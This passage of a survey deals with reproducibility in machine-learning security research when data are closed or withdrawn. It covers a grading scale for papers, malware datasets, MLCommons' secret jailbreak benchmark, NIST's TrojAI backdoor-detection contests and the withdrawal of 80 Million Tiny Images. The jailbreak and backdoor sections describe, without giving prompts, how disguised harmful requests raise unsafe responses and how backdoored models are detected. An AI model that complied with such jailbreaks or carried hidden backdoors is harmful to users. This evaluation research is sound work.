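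Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, met similar obstacles when they tried to combine defences in one system. They chose 35 methods for protecting machine-learning models, covering robustness, privacy, fairness and proof of ownership. Eleven had no public code, and six had bugs that nobody could fix. The team set aside another four because they were designed for tables instead of images. The remaining 14 worked, some only after small changes such as updating old packages.

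Sharma and colleagues succeeded with 70% of the 20 defences they tried, far above the 22% in *AutoAdvExBench*. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Sharma and colleagues hand-picked well-known defences and were willing to adapt the code. They tested all 20 on CIFAR-10, so data were not an obstacle here either.

Papers that apply machine learning to security have a poorer record. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 such papers from four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. According to the summary in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), 298 papers came with code or other material, 46% of these packages ran, and 20% reproduced the published results. Even if the 20% refers to all 298 packages, outsiders could confirm the results of only about 60 papers, or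 8% of the 744.

In research on defences that use generative adversarial networks, the missing part is usually the code. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found public material from the authors for only 17 of 231 experimental studies. Sixteen of the 17 had released code and four had released data. Yet 204 of the 231 studies used well-known public datasets, and only two relied on private ones. (The reviewers could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they looked for, so the shares for the whole field may differ.)

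Knowing that two studies used the same public dataset is not enough to compare their results, though. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues identified 150 pairs of results that apparently used the same dataset and the same measure. They could not establish for any pair that the two studies had divided and prepared the data in the same way, and six pairs compared a study with itself. About 31% of the studies did not describe how they had separated test data from training data, and only two reported a random seed, the number that lets others repeat a random choice. If nobody recorded which items a random test set contains, that test set is undisclosed even when the full dataset is public.

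Data can also disappear without anyone withholding them. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, mentions a study of website cookies that had won an award for its supporting material. When researchers tried to repeat the study, 14.9% of the web addresses no longer worked.

For image defences, then, old software and poor instructions are a greater obstacle than closed data. Malware detectors and language-model filters more often depend on data that outsiders can't get. Closed data are also harder to overcome than old software, because neither a programmer nor an AI agent can recreate 1,447 unknown files. A patient programmer can update an old library, and AI agents increasingly do such work. The agent built by Heye and colleagues set up 28% of the runnable packages without help, and current coding agents would probably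 manage more.

### Grading a paper with closed data

Reviewers need a way to assess papers with closed data without rejecting them all or accepting every figure on trust. Existing scales offer limited help. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, rates papers as partly, mostly or fully reproducible, and gives the top rating only to those that release code, data and settings. On such a scale, two papers can both be "partly reproducible" even though outsiders can attack one defence and can't run the other at all.

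A more useful grade depends on which of the five checks remain possible. The reviewer can work in four steps.

The first step is to write out the claim, naming the defence, the attacker, the data, the measure and, if the defence protects a language model, the judge. If the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify one of these, its authors should supply it before anyone discusses access to the data.

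The reviewer should download all the files that the paper describes as public, load a few examples and compare the number of items with the number reported. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that available material can be inspected, but its existence doesn't prove that it is complete, that it runs or that anyone has reproduced the result.

The reviewer goes through the five checks, notes whether an outsider could do each one fully, partly or not at all, and then picks the closest grade. If a paper falls between two grades, the lower one is safer.

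**4. Match the wording to the grade.** The table uses an imaginary classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 70%.

| Grade | What outsiders have | What they can check | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training data, test data, trained defence and code | All five points | "The defence has a robust accuracy of 70% on this dataset against this attacker." |
| B | Test data and trained defence | The result, and stronger attacks on the same cases | "This trained model scores 70% on this dataset. Leakage has not been ruled out, and the gain may come from private training data." |
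| C | Trained defence, or access to it | Its performance on other data | "The developers report 70% on private data. On a public dataset, outsiders measured the following." |
| D | Code, perhaps with a result for each example | The method on public data, and the arithmetic | "The developers report 70% for a model that others cannot test. Retrained on public data, the method scored as follows." |
| E | The paper | Whether its numbers agree with one another | "The developers report 70% on data that outsiders cannot examine." |

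For grades C and D, the second sentence is allowed only after someone has made the measurement. Until then, the wording for grade E applies. Whatever the grade, a claim that one defence is better than another also needs results for both on the same test data. If each team used its own private data, the reviewer should ask for both scores without a ranking.

The Adobe classifier would get a C, which was enough disclosure for Anderson and Roth to discover its false alarms. PE-Miner belongs at or near the bottom of the scale, because outsiders lacked some of the features as well as the harmless files. Its accuracy figures may have been right, but those who cited it would have seen from the wording for grade E that nobody else had confirmed them.

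*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that remove the safety training from openly released language models. The researchers promise to release the code, the settings, the numerical verdicts, and lists of the data with hashes, but they withhold the decoy texts used in the defence, the models' harmful answers and the trained models. Outsiders could therefore recalculate the statistics and run the method with their own decoy texts, but they could not attack the original models or judge the answers again. The paper's policy on supporting material states that public code alone does not reproduce the withheld material, which makes the reviewer's job easier.

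These grades measure only how far outsiders can check a claim. A paper with grade E may be entirely correct, and one with grade A may have used a weak attack. The grades also don't indicate whether withholding the data was justified.

Authors can often raise their grade without publishing anything sensitive. A company that can't release its customers' files may be able to release the trained detector, which moves the paper from E to C. If it can't do that, it can publish the code and report an additional result on a public dataset, so others can repeat at least that part. When the raw data have to stay private, Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues recommend publishing the origin of the data, the feature definitions, the class balance and the rules for the split.

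*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a team with closed data may still be able to publish its code and register its analysis plan before it begins. A registered plan would not help outsiders find leaked test data, but it would make it harder for the team to try 20 variants of a defence and report only the best.

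## Choosing what to release and to whom

Developers who can't publish a whole dataset can usually publish part of it. They can release a malware collection as working files, as files altered so that they won't run, as features with hashes, or as code that fetches the files from a paid service. Developers can also restrict who gets the data. Under gated access, only people who apply, identify themselves or accept terms receive a copy. The organiser of a sealed test set keeps the data secret and runs other people's systems on it, so nobody else receives a copy.

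The table compares what outsiders can do in each case, assuming that the developers also publish the trained defence and its code.

| Form of release | Rerun the result | Retrain the defence | Try a new adaptive attack | Audit the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disarmed malware, features for the rest (SOREL-20M) | If the defence uses the published features | If the defence uses the published features | Partly: the altered malware won't run, so testers can't see whether it still works | Malware: yes. Harmless files: features only |
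| Features and hashes (first EMBER) | If the defence uses these features | If the defence uses these features | Only on the features | Partly, by looking up hashes |
| Code and a paid key (EMBER2024) | Subscribers | Subscribers | Subscribers | Subscribers |
| Gated access | Approved users | Approved users, if the terms allow it | Approved users, if the terms allow it | Approved users |
| Sealed test set | The organiser | Only if the training data are public | Only with the organiser's help | People the organiser admits |

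### Why some models need the files themselves

Anderson and Roth acknowledge that the first EMBER can't support experiments on models like MalConv, which read a program's raw bytes in order. EMBER's features only summarize each file. One group counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and others record properties such as the file's size, sections and imported functions. Many different files share the same byte counts, just as "listen" and "silent" share the same letters, so nobody can rebuild a file from its features.

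Missing files also limit research on detectors that do use features. A researcher with only the features can change the numbers until a detector classifies them as harmless, but can't tell whether any working program has those numbers. This matters because an attacker has to change a real program. The researcher also can't calculate new features, such as those Joyce and colleagues added when they expanded the EMBER format from 2,381 features to 2,568.

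The hashes are a partial workaround. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) notes that VirusTotal's customers can download the 1.1 terabytes of files behind EMBER's 2018 edition. EMBER2024 comes with code that automates the download. Joyce and colleagues concede that a commercial malware feed may be too expensive for independent researchers. The arrangement also works only while one company keeps the files and sells access to them.

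Researchers without a subscription can often find the malware but not the harmless files. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of defences that read whole files, built one of its two malware datasets by using published hashes to fetch malicious programs from VirusShare, a free collection. The researchers took the other programs from a virtual machine and assumed they were harmless. This makes the experiment possible, but a detector trained this way may learn to recognise the software on that machine, much as Adobe's classifier may have learned to recognise Windows files.

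A features-only release can still be very useful. Joyce and colleagues report that more than 600 papers from over 350 institutions have cited the first EMBER dataset. With a language model's help, they classified 36.2% of the citing papers as defensive security and 18.1% as offensive security, which includes evading detectors. Teachers also use the dataset, and some have evidently asked for the harmless files, which its makers still can't legally provide.

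### Disarmed malware

SOREL-20M, the Sophos and ReversingLabs dataset, covers nearly 20 million Windows programs from January 2017 to April 2019. According to Harang and Rudd's *SOREL-20M* (2020), it includes 9,919,251 malicious files, complete except for two header fields that Sophos set to zero so that Windows won't run them. For the harmless files, it includes features and other metadata but not the files, because of concerns about intellectual property.

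SOREL-20M's size allows more precise measurement of low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the 100,000 harmless test files in the first EMBER dataset produce about 100 false alarms, which gives a margin of error of about ±20% of the rate. SOREL-20M's suggested test set has 2,834,441 harmless files, so the same rate produces about 2,800 false alarms and a margin below ±4%. Researchers can make this measurement from the features alone, provided that the detector uses those features.

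SOREL-20M supplies malware but no harmless files for testing detectors that read whole files. Harang and Rudd point out that researchers can use it to compare how much malware these detectors catch at different thresholds. To compare false-positive rates, researchers need to find harmless files elsewhere.

Disarming can also introduce a shortcut. If researchers train a raw-byte model on disarmed malware and ordinary harmless programs, the two zeroed fields separate the classes perfectly. The model could score close to 100% without learning anything about malware, then fail on working malware. Zeroing the same fields in the harmless files, and in every file the finished detector scans, would remove this clue.

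SOREL-20M identifies each malicious file by the hash of the original, which differs from the hash of the disarmed copy. Users can use the published hash to find the original on another service, but not to confirm that the disarmed file arrived undamaged.

In *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), its announcement of the release, Sophos AI argues that attackers would need skill and time to restore the disarmed malware and have easier sources. Because the malware had already circulated for some time, the company also expects that antivirus products will recognise most of it and that the servers it reports to are gone, but it gives no measurements for either claim. The comparison with easier sources is the most persuasive argument, since VirusShare already distributes malware that has not been disarmed.

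### The case for secrecy

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* makes a detailed argument for withholding a test. MLCommons sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight language models. It then disguised the requests with 12 known jailbreak attacks and sent them again. It left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the automatic judge. With the other 11, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that MLCommons calls the resilience gap.

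The average gap over all eight models was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21. The five larger models must therefore have had a mean gap of about zero. Three of the five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have recognised the disguises and refused, or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread their answers. MLCommons says it can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

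MLCommons publishes its classification of attacks, the rules for scoring answers and the judge's measured error rates. It withholds the identities of the attacks, the disguised prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It also withholds each model's results by category of harm and type of attack. Authorised auditors and researchers may examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

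One reason to restrict release is the risk of misuse. Developers can't patch open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an attack that works today may work on those copies indefinitely. Because publication is irreversible, MLCommons judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It asked how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether what attackers lack is information or materials. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

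MLCommons invented none of the attacks, which weakens this argument. They come from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, many of which an attacker could also read. But MLCommons tried different settings for each attack and kept those that succeeded most often against three models, so a published set would save an attacker that work.

The second reason is that developers could fit their models to a public test. They can train a model to refuse the published prompts, or adjust its answers until a published judge passes them, without making it safer against other attacks. Liu showed that this risk is real by finding BIPIA attacks in PIGuard's training data.

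Keeping prompts secret can limit which models an organiser can test. Sending a prompt to a company's hosted model may give that company a copy, and some providers' terms may also forbid such tests. MLCommons left closed models out of this version of its benchmark partly to keep control of its prompts, so the results don't cover the closed models that most people use.

AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts for each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can use the practice set to find weaknesses and learn how the test works, while the official set determines the grade. A much higher score on the practice set than on the official set would suggest that a model had been fitted to the practice prompts.

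The jailbreak benchmark does not yet benefit from the division between practice and official prompts. MLCommons drew all 264 requests from the practice set of about 12,000 prompts, so developers could have trained their models on the undisguised requests. Such training would lower the rate of unsafe responses without an attack. If it didn't carry over to disguised requests, it could also widen the gap between that rate and the rate under attack. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from the official set.

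### What outsiders lose

Outsiders found many of the faults described so far in public test sets. Access to the data let Barz and Denzler find the duplicates in CIFAR-10 and let Souly and colleagues count AdvBench's 24 requests about bombs. A sealed test may contain just as many faults, but only the organiser and its auditors can find them.

The jailbreak benchmark's own figures show how much this matters. MLCommons compared its judge with human labels on a set of 859 answers. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made errors at the same rates in the benchmark itself, and t is the true share of unsafe responses, then:

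> share flagged as unsafe = 0.836 × t + 0.379 × (1 − t)

At the error rates measured on the labelled answers, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's published figures are only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower on the benchmark than on the labelled answers, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. This leaves both the judge's error rates on the benchmark and the true share of unsafe responses unknown. Anyone with the responses could estimate both by labelling a random sample, but without them outsiders can only show that the published figures are inconsistent.

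The ranking of models is uncertain for the same reason. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which cancels errors that the judge makes equally often on all models. It acknowledges that errors that depend on the style or length of a model's answers don't cancel. An outsider would need the answers to check whether a model got its grade because of such errors.

Outsiders also cannot try a stronger attack on the original prompts. They have to build a new test, and the organiser can attribute any difference in results to the new prompts.

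Readers also have to trust the organiser to find and admit its own mistakes. MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped to create the attacks. After running the test, it discovered that one of the eight models, a Qwen model, had generated prompts for one attack and helped to select the settings. MLCommons kept the model, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the grade. MLCommons acted well, but outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem.

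Outside audits could replace some of this trust. So far, MLCommons mentions only one review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code. An auditor from outside the consortium who was free to publish disagreements would be more convincing.

### GARD as the open counterpart

The US defence research agency DARPA took the opposite approach in its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2021) announced that the programme's researchers had released four resources:

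- Armory, a platform for testing defences against known attacks.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, which existed before GARD.
- APRICOT, a set of photographs containing printed patches designed to fool systems that detect objects.
- A collection of defences from Google Research that are known to be broken, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

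Bruce Draper, who led GARD, compared this with cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. The comparison is a good argument for publishing defences and attack code, but a weaker one for publishing test items. Cryptographers publish their methods but keep their keys secret, and ciphers have no equivalent to a model that scores better because it has memorised the test items.

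GARD published its test items. According to Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, the software downloads the data from a public server, including APRICOT's 138 development images and 873 test images. A developer could train on the test images, and the score alone wouldn't reveal it. But publication also lets anyone check the labels, rerun a published result or search a defence's training data for the images.

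The form of the images determines which attacks researchers can try. The photographs in APRICOT already contain the patches, so every defence is tested against the same fixed attacks. A related dataset, D-APRICOT, has green screens in the scenes where software can insert newly designed patches, so researchers can create an adaptive attack for each defence. A developer who wants outsiders to try stronger attacks should, wherever possible, publish the material in a form that lets them insert their own.

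Openness carried relatively little risk for GARD, because photographs of patches are far less dangerous than tested jailbreak prompts. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and a DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of GARD's tools. GARD shows that a large programme can release its test data, but it doesn't settle what MLCommons should do with its prompts.

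### Tests that stay hidden for a while

A test set can be kept secret temporarily. In the TrojAI programme, NIST tested methods for detecting backdoors (which the programme calls trojans) in AI models. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) explain in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* that contestants submit software, NIST runs it on data the contestants have never seen, and a public leaderboard lists the scores.

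For each round, NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. It gave contestants some of the models, told them which of those had backdoors, and kept the rest hidden. Contestants packaged their detectors so that NIST could run them without the contestants' help on machines cut off from the internet. NIST also limited how often each team could submit, since every score gives a team a little information about the hidden models.

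NIST withheld the hidden models from contestants because they might have solved some cases by hand, and the programme's goal was to produce detectors that work automatically. Sending out the models and asking for answers would have been easier for everyone, since research code is often hard to keep running without the people who wrote it.

Most rounds had a second hidden set, the holdout, to reveal whether teams had adapted to the first through repeated submissions. The measure in the first round was cross-entropy loss:

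> loss = −average of ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer

A detector that answers "50%" every time has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The target was half that, 0.3465, which a detector reaches by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% each time.

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five runs, from four teams, that had met the target on the first hidden set. On the holdout, three met it again, with losses of 0.22 to 0.28, and two missed it, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41. Without the holdout, all five would have counted as successes. NIST concluded that contestants collectively had not overfitted the first set. This is fair for the two teams that met the target again, but the evidence on the other two is unclear. Their margins of error were about 0.12 and 0.13, so they may have adapted to the first set or merely been lucky on it.

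NIST then announced that it would publish both hidden sets and opened a second round with new models. Publishing a hidden test set once it is retired lets outsiders do most of the checks they couldn't do while it was secret. They can look for faulty models, rerun the winning detectors and find out which backdoors the detectors missed.

Organizers who keep the submitted software can also run tests that would be impossible with only a table of scores. When NIST opened the third round, Kulp-McDowall announced that NIST had automatically run all the detectors still in its shared folder on the new hidden models. This was a form of replication, because it tested each detector on new data without further work by its authors.

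The results still apply only to the models in each round, and NIST warns on its leaderboard that the scores do not indicate how good a detector is in general. Hiding the data also doesn't remove its flaws. Throughout the programme, detectors mistook ordinary classification errors for signs of a backdoor, and NIST had to train accurate models to reduce the problem.

Retired data also need accurate descriptions. NIST's public catalogue entry *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers the 144 holdout models from round 10. Its title correctly labels them a holdout set, but its description begins by calling them training data. A developer who believed the description could train on the models and then report an inflated score on them.

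Producing fresh hidden tests takes substantial resources. NIST produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets over the whole programme. The early image rounds had at least 100 models in each hidden set, but one of the three datasets of large language models had only 12 in its test set, and none of the three had a holdout set. By the formula for zero failures, a detector that judged all 12 correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 22%.

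Retirement also works better for some data than for others. A published model with a known backdoor is of little use to attackers, but a retired jailbreak prompt may still work on every open-weight model it worked on before, so an organiser can't assume old prompts are safe to release.

### Releasing a dataset in parts

An organiser who has to keep the prompts secret can still publish the verdict on each answer, identifying the requests, attacks and models only by number. If results by category would help attackers find a model's weaknesses, the organiser can leave the categories out.

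Sometimes the more detailed results are worth releasing. MLCommons had planned to treat results on child sexual exploitation as cautiously as those on weapons, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons now expects to publish them once it can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

An organiser can also publish a hash of the sealed test before the first evaluation. Auditors who later receive the data can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced difficult items. Publishing a hash takes little effort and reveals no prompts, provided that the organiser hashes the whole set as one file. Separate hashes of short prompts would let people check guesses at their wording.

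Gated access suits data that many researchers need but shouldn't be posted openly. SORRY-Bench, for example, restricts access to its prompts. With gating, an organiser has a record of who received a copy and can bind them to terms, but can't stop an approved user from training on the data or passing them on. Gating may therefore be enough if the organiser is mainly worried about casual misuse, but one mainly worried about models being fitted to the test needs to keep the test set private.

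### What conferences require

Conference rules may limit authors' choice. The two security conferences with the most detailed rules both require an "Open Science" appendix with every submission. The table summarises USENIX's rules for 2027 and the 2026 rules in ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*.

| | USENIX Security 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the appendix must contain | A description of the data, code and other material and how to get them, or the reasons for withholding them | A list of everything needed to evaluate the main claims, with access for reviewers, and a reason for each item withheld |
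| Examples of accepted reasons | Licences, adversarial risk, harm to the people studied; legal constraints or a non-disclosure agreement if even reviewers can't have access | Licences, responsible disclosure, safety or privacy of the people studied, danger from releasing attack methods too early |
| If full release is impossible | Show the material to reviewers in confidence where possible | Partial, synthetic or redacted material; a representative sample if files over about 1 GB can't be hosted anonymously |
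| After acceptance | Authors must publish everything that can be public | The conference encourages a permanent public copy |

Both conferences therefore accept the main reason for withholding jailbreak prompts, but they expect authors to show reviewers as much as they can. At CCS, reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim and find the reason for withholding material unconvincing. Confidential access helps reviewers judge the paper, but it doesn't let later readers check the result. A small sample is also of limited use, because reviewers can't use it to check for leakage between the full training and test sets.

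USENIX accepts papers only if their authors publish whatever material can be made public, and a committee checks the links. For 2026, USENIX also warned that it would reject accepted papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason, and secartifacts' *Submission instructions* add that papers failing the availability check lose their acceptance. For 2027, however, USENIX has stopped taking replication papers. Authors will still have to publish their data, but outsiders who repeat an old experiment with it will have one fewer place to report their results.

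Other venues' rules on sharing data vary widely. The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets requires authors to publish their data on acceptance, which would rule out a permanently sealed test. IEEE S&P "strongly encouraged" authors whose papers were accepted for 2026 to share their material, and NDSS made submitting it optional in the same year. Acceptance at a leading security conference therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the team can obtain the data.

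## Keeping published results usable when a dataset is withdrawn or changes

A public dataset may become unusable within a few years because its makers withdraw it, the links in it stop working, or the software that reads it no longer installs. Published robustness claims then become harder to check, even if the researchers did everything right at the time. This happened to defences that used 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came.

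### Half a million extra images

80 Million Tiny Images is a collection of images found by entering keywords into image search engines and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labeled subset of it. By 2019 researchers suspected that adversarial training needed far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the parent collection was the obvious source of more.

Most of the 79,302,017 pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes, and their keywords are unreliable. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to find the useful ones. It learned CIFAR-10's ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these", from a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. It could tell CIFAR-10 images from other pictures 93.8% of the time. Removing near-duplicates of CIFAR-10's test images left 65.8 million candidates. For each of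 the ten classes, the team kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it most confidently, which gave them 500,000 images, ten times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set.

A second classifier, trained only on CIFAR-10 and without adversarial examples, supplied the labels. It correctly classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10's test images but probably did worse on the new ones, since many of the images it labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The team left these mistakes in, partly because researchers who gather extra data for other tasks would face similar ones.

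Adversarial training on both sets gave a robust accuracy of 62.5%, about eight points above the 54.1% that a network of the same design reached without the 500,000 extra images. Using only 100,000 of the extra images gave roughly half that gain.

Carmon and colleagues also ran the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that comes with 531,000 additional training images. They hid the labels of these images and again used a classifier to predict them. Robust accuracy rose from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the true labels would have raised it only to 86.4%. SVHN is unrelated to 80 Million Tiny Images, so the later withdrawal of that dataset did not affect this half of the evidence.

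### The withdrawal

In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited 80 Million Tiny Images and found slurs among its labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* mentions nearly 2,000 images labelled with one racial slur, as well as sexual photographs taken without consent. The dataset's makers took it offline permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020), they said they had taken the keywords automatically from WordNet, a database of English words. They doubted that anyone could find every offensive picture by hand because the dataset had so many images and they were so small.

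The quoted statement does not mention datasets derived from the collection, so anyone who held the 500,000 extra images had to decide whether the request to delete "the dataset" covered them. The complaint about labels hardly applies to these images, because their new labels came from a classifier that could assign only classes such as "cat" and "truck". The complaint about the pictures might apply, because software had chosen them. The case for keeping CIFAR-10 is stronger, because people had looked at its images to label them. Researchers still use it and CIFAR-100, which came from the same collection.

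The CIFAR-10 result still holds, but outsiders can check less of it. Carmon and colleagues had published their trained classifier, and the test images were still available, so others could attack it again. RobustBench used a stronger set of attacks and lists the classifier's accuracy under attack as 59.53% instead of 62.5%. TRADES, the best earlier method that used no extra data, fell from 55.4% to 53.08%, so most of the gap between them remained. But researchers who deleted the extra images can't retrain the classifier or search its training data for leakage. For them, the study dropped from A to B on the five-grade scale for papers with closed data.

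Some researchers continued to publish results that relied on the withdrawn images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) gives 65.87% as the best robust accuracy then achieved with extra data. RobustBench dates the paper behind that figure to October 2020, some months after the withdrawal, although the training may have happened earlier.

Face datasets show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three such datasets, including Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's campus footage, and found that derived datasets kept withdrawn material in circulation. MegaFace is also offline, but datasets derived from it are still available and in use.

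Researchers who keep using withdrawn images may need them to compare a new training method fairly with an old one, so continued use is not always careless. An acceptable replacement would remove much of that need.

### Generated images as a replacement

Gowal and colleagues offered a replacement in 2021. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, on only the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then ran adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

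With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%. The best earlier result without extra data was 57.14%, and the same method had reached 65.87% with extra real images. The 0.23-point difference between generated and real images is well within the margin of error on 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues concluded that researchers no longer needed the withdrawn collection.

Gowal and colleagues argue that images generated by a model trained on only 50,000 images can still help if they are varied and differ from the originals, even if they are not realistic. To test this, they generated a million blurry pictures from simple statistics of each class's pixels. Making these pictures 20% of the training mixture raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. That gain is about as large as the margin of error for a single score, so the much larger gain from the diffusion model is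 better evidence that generated images help.

The diffusion model that generated the replacement images was trained on CIFAR-10, a subset of the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images that people had labelled. The replacement images therefore still derive from the withdrawn collection, though only from that subset. A complete provenance record for them should include both datasets.

Later teams generated far more images. The best classifier in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* was trained on 300 million, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The paper predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computation researchers add, and estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Replacing a free download with generated images thus greatly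 increased the computation needed to repeat the best results.

Researchers can reduce that cost by publishing the images they generate. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained on sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images that another team had released in 2023. They also used the diffusion model in a second way, by training the classifier to develop internal features similar to the diffusion model's own. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

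| Generated images | Network | Without the new method | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The new method added between 0.55 and 2.44 points. Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 20 million on the same network added almost four points, although part of this may come from longer training. Comparing two methods is therefore unreliable unless both used the same number of generated images.

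### What the "extra data" mark covers

When Croce and colleagues introduced RobustBench's mark for extra training data, that data was often the set Carmon and colleagues had collected.

In the main CIFAR-10 table, 26 of the 98 defended models have this mark. Another 22 have no mark, but a note gives the number of generated images they used. The other 50 have neither, and the best of them ranks 38th, with 58.09%. The best unmarked model overall is the one trained on 300 million generated images, with 73.71%. A reader who looks only at the mark would put these two models in the same category, despite the gap of almost 16 points.

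Leaving generated images unmarked is defensible if the generator learned only from CIFAR-10's training set, because no outside pictures were involved and the mark keeps a clear meaning. But RobustBench does not apply this rule consistently. The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, is the top-ranked model with a processing step added after training, yet only MeanSparse has the mark. The table includes no explanation for the difference.

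The same mark also covers both images from the withdrawn collection and a model first trained on ImageNet, so readers cannot tell from the table alone which results the withdrawal affected. Separate columns for the data source and the number of images would solve both problems.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of all 186 models in four of RobustBench's tables, as they stood in July 2026, with that of undefended classifiers. Extra data were used by 26.5% of models in the main CIFAR-10 table and 23.7% of CIFAR-100 models, but by only one of the 30 ImageNet models. The newest model dated from 2024, so results such as those of Huang and colleagues were missing. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top robust models on RobustBench use generated data. This is true of the first ten models in the CIFAR-10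 table, some of which build on another model that used generated data.

Bunzel's comparison also shows that a published table can change like any other dataset. The accuracies of undefended classifiers came from Papers with Code, a collection of leaderboards that Hugging Face has since trimmed. Only 20 to 22 undefended classifiers remained for each CIFAR dataset. In the paper's figures, the reference accuracy for ImageNet is 93.58%, but the best single score in its tables is 91.00%, so the two can't come from the same data. The figures may use an older copy of the leaderboard, but readers would need a dated copy of each version to check.

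### When the dataset is a list of web addresses

Makers of image collections often publish web addresses instead of files, as LAION did, to avoid distributing other people's photographs. Each laboratory then downloads its own copy, and the copies differ. Suppose that 1% of the addresses stop working each month. A laboratory that starts two years after another will get only 79% of the same files:

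> 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

When a photo site closes or a user deletes an account, many similar pictures disappear together. The second laboratory may therefore lose most of its pictures of one kind, and that loss may account for a difference between the two laboratories' scores. Random losses would only make its sample smaller.

Changed contents are harder to notice than dead links. A URL may still work but return a different picture, or a placeholder reading "image not available". Download software saves the new file with the old label, so two laboratories can have the same number of files but different data.

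The makers can expose such changes by publishing a hash for every file. A laboratory can then leave out the files that don't match and report how many it removed. Websites sometimes recompress or resize pictures, which changes an ordinary hash even though the picture looks the same. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, can identify these harmless changes. Two laboratories with different copies can also use the hashes to find the files they share and compare their results on only those files.

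A hash cannot restore a lost file, so somebody has to keep a dated snapshot of the files. Copyright may prevent the snapshot from being published, but the EU's research exception lets research organisations keep copies to verify results. When a photographer deletes a picture from a website, anyone who later downloads the dataset from a list of web addresses will no longer get it, but it remains in stored snapshots. Whoever keeps a snapshot therefore needs a way to handle removal requests and should release a new version after acting on them.

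LAION's cleaned dataset is a good example of how to publish such a change. Its new name, Re-LAION-5B, distinguishes it from the original. Anyone who holds the old list can compare it with the new one and delete the removed entries from their copy and from any datasets they derived from it.

### When the software stops working

An intact dataset can still become unusable if the software needed to process it goes out of date. EMBER's original feature code relied on an old version of LIEF, a library for reading program files, and became hard to install. EMBER2024 came with new code that calculates a larger set of features. A detector trained on the old features can't use the new ones directly, so testing it on recent malware still requires the old code.

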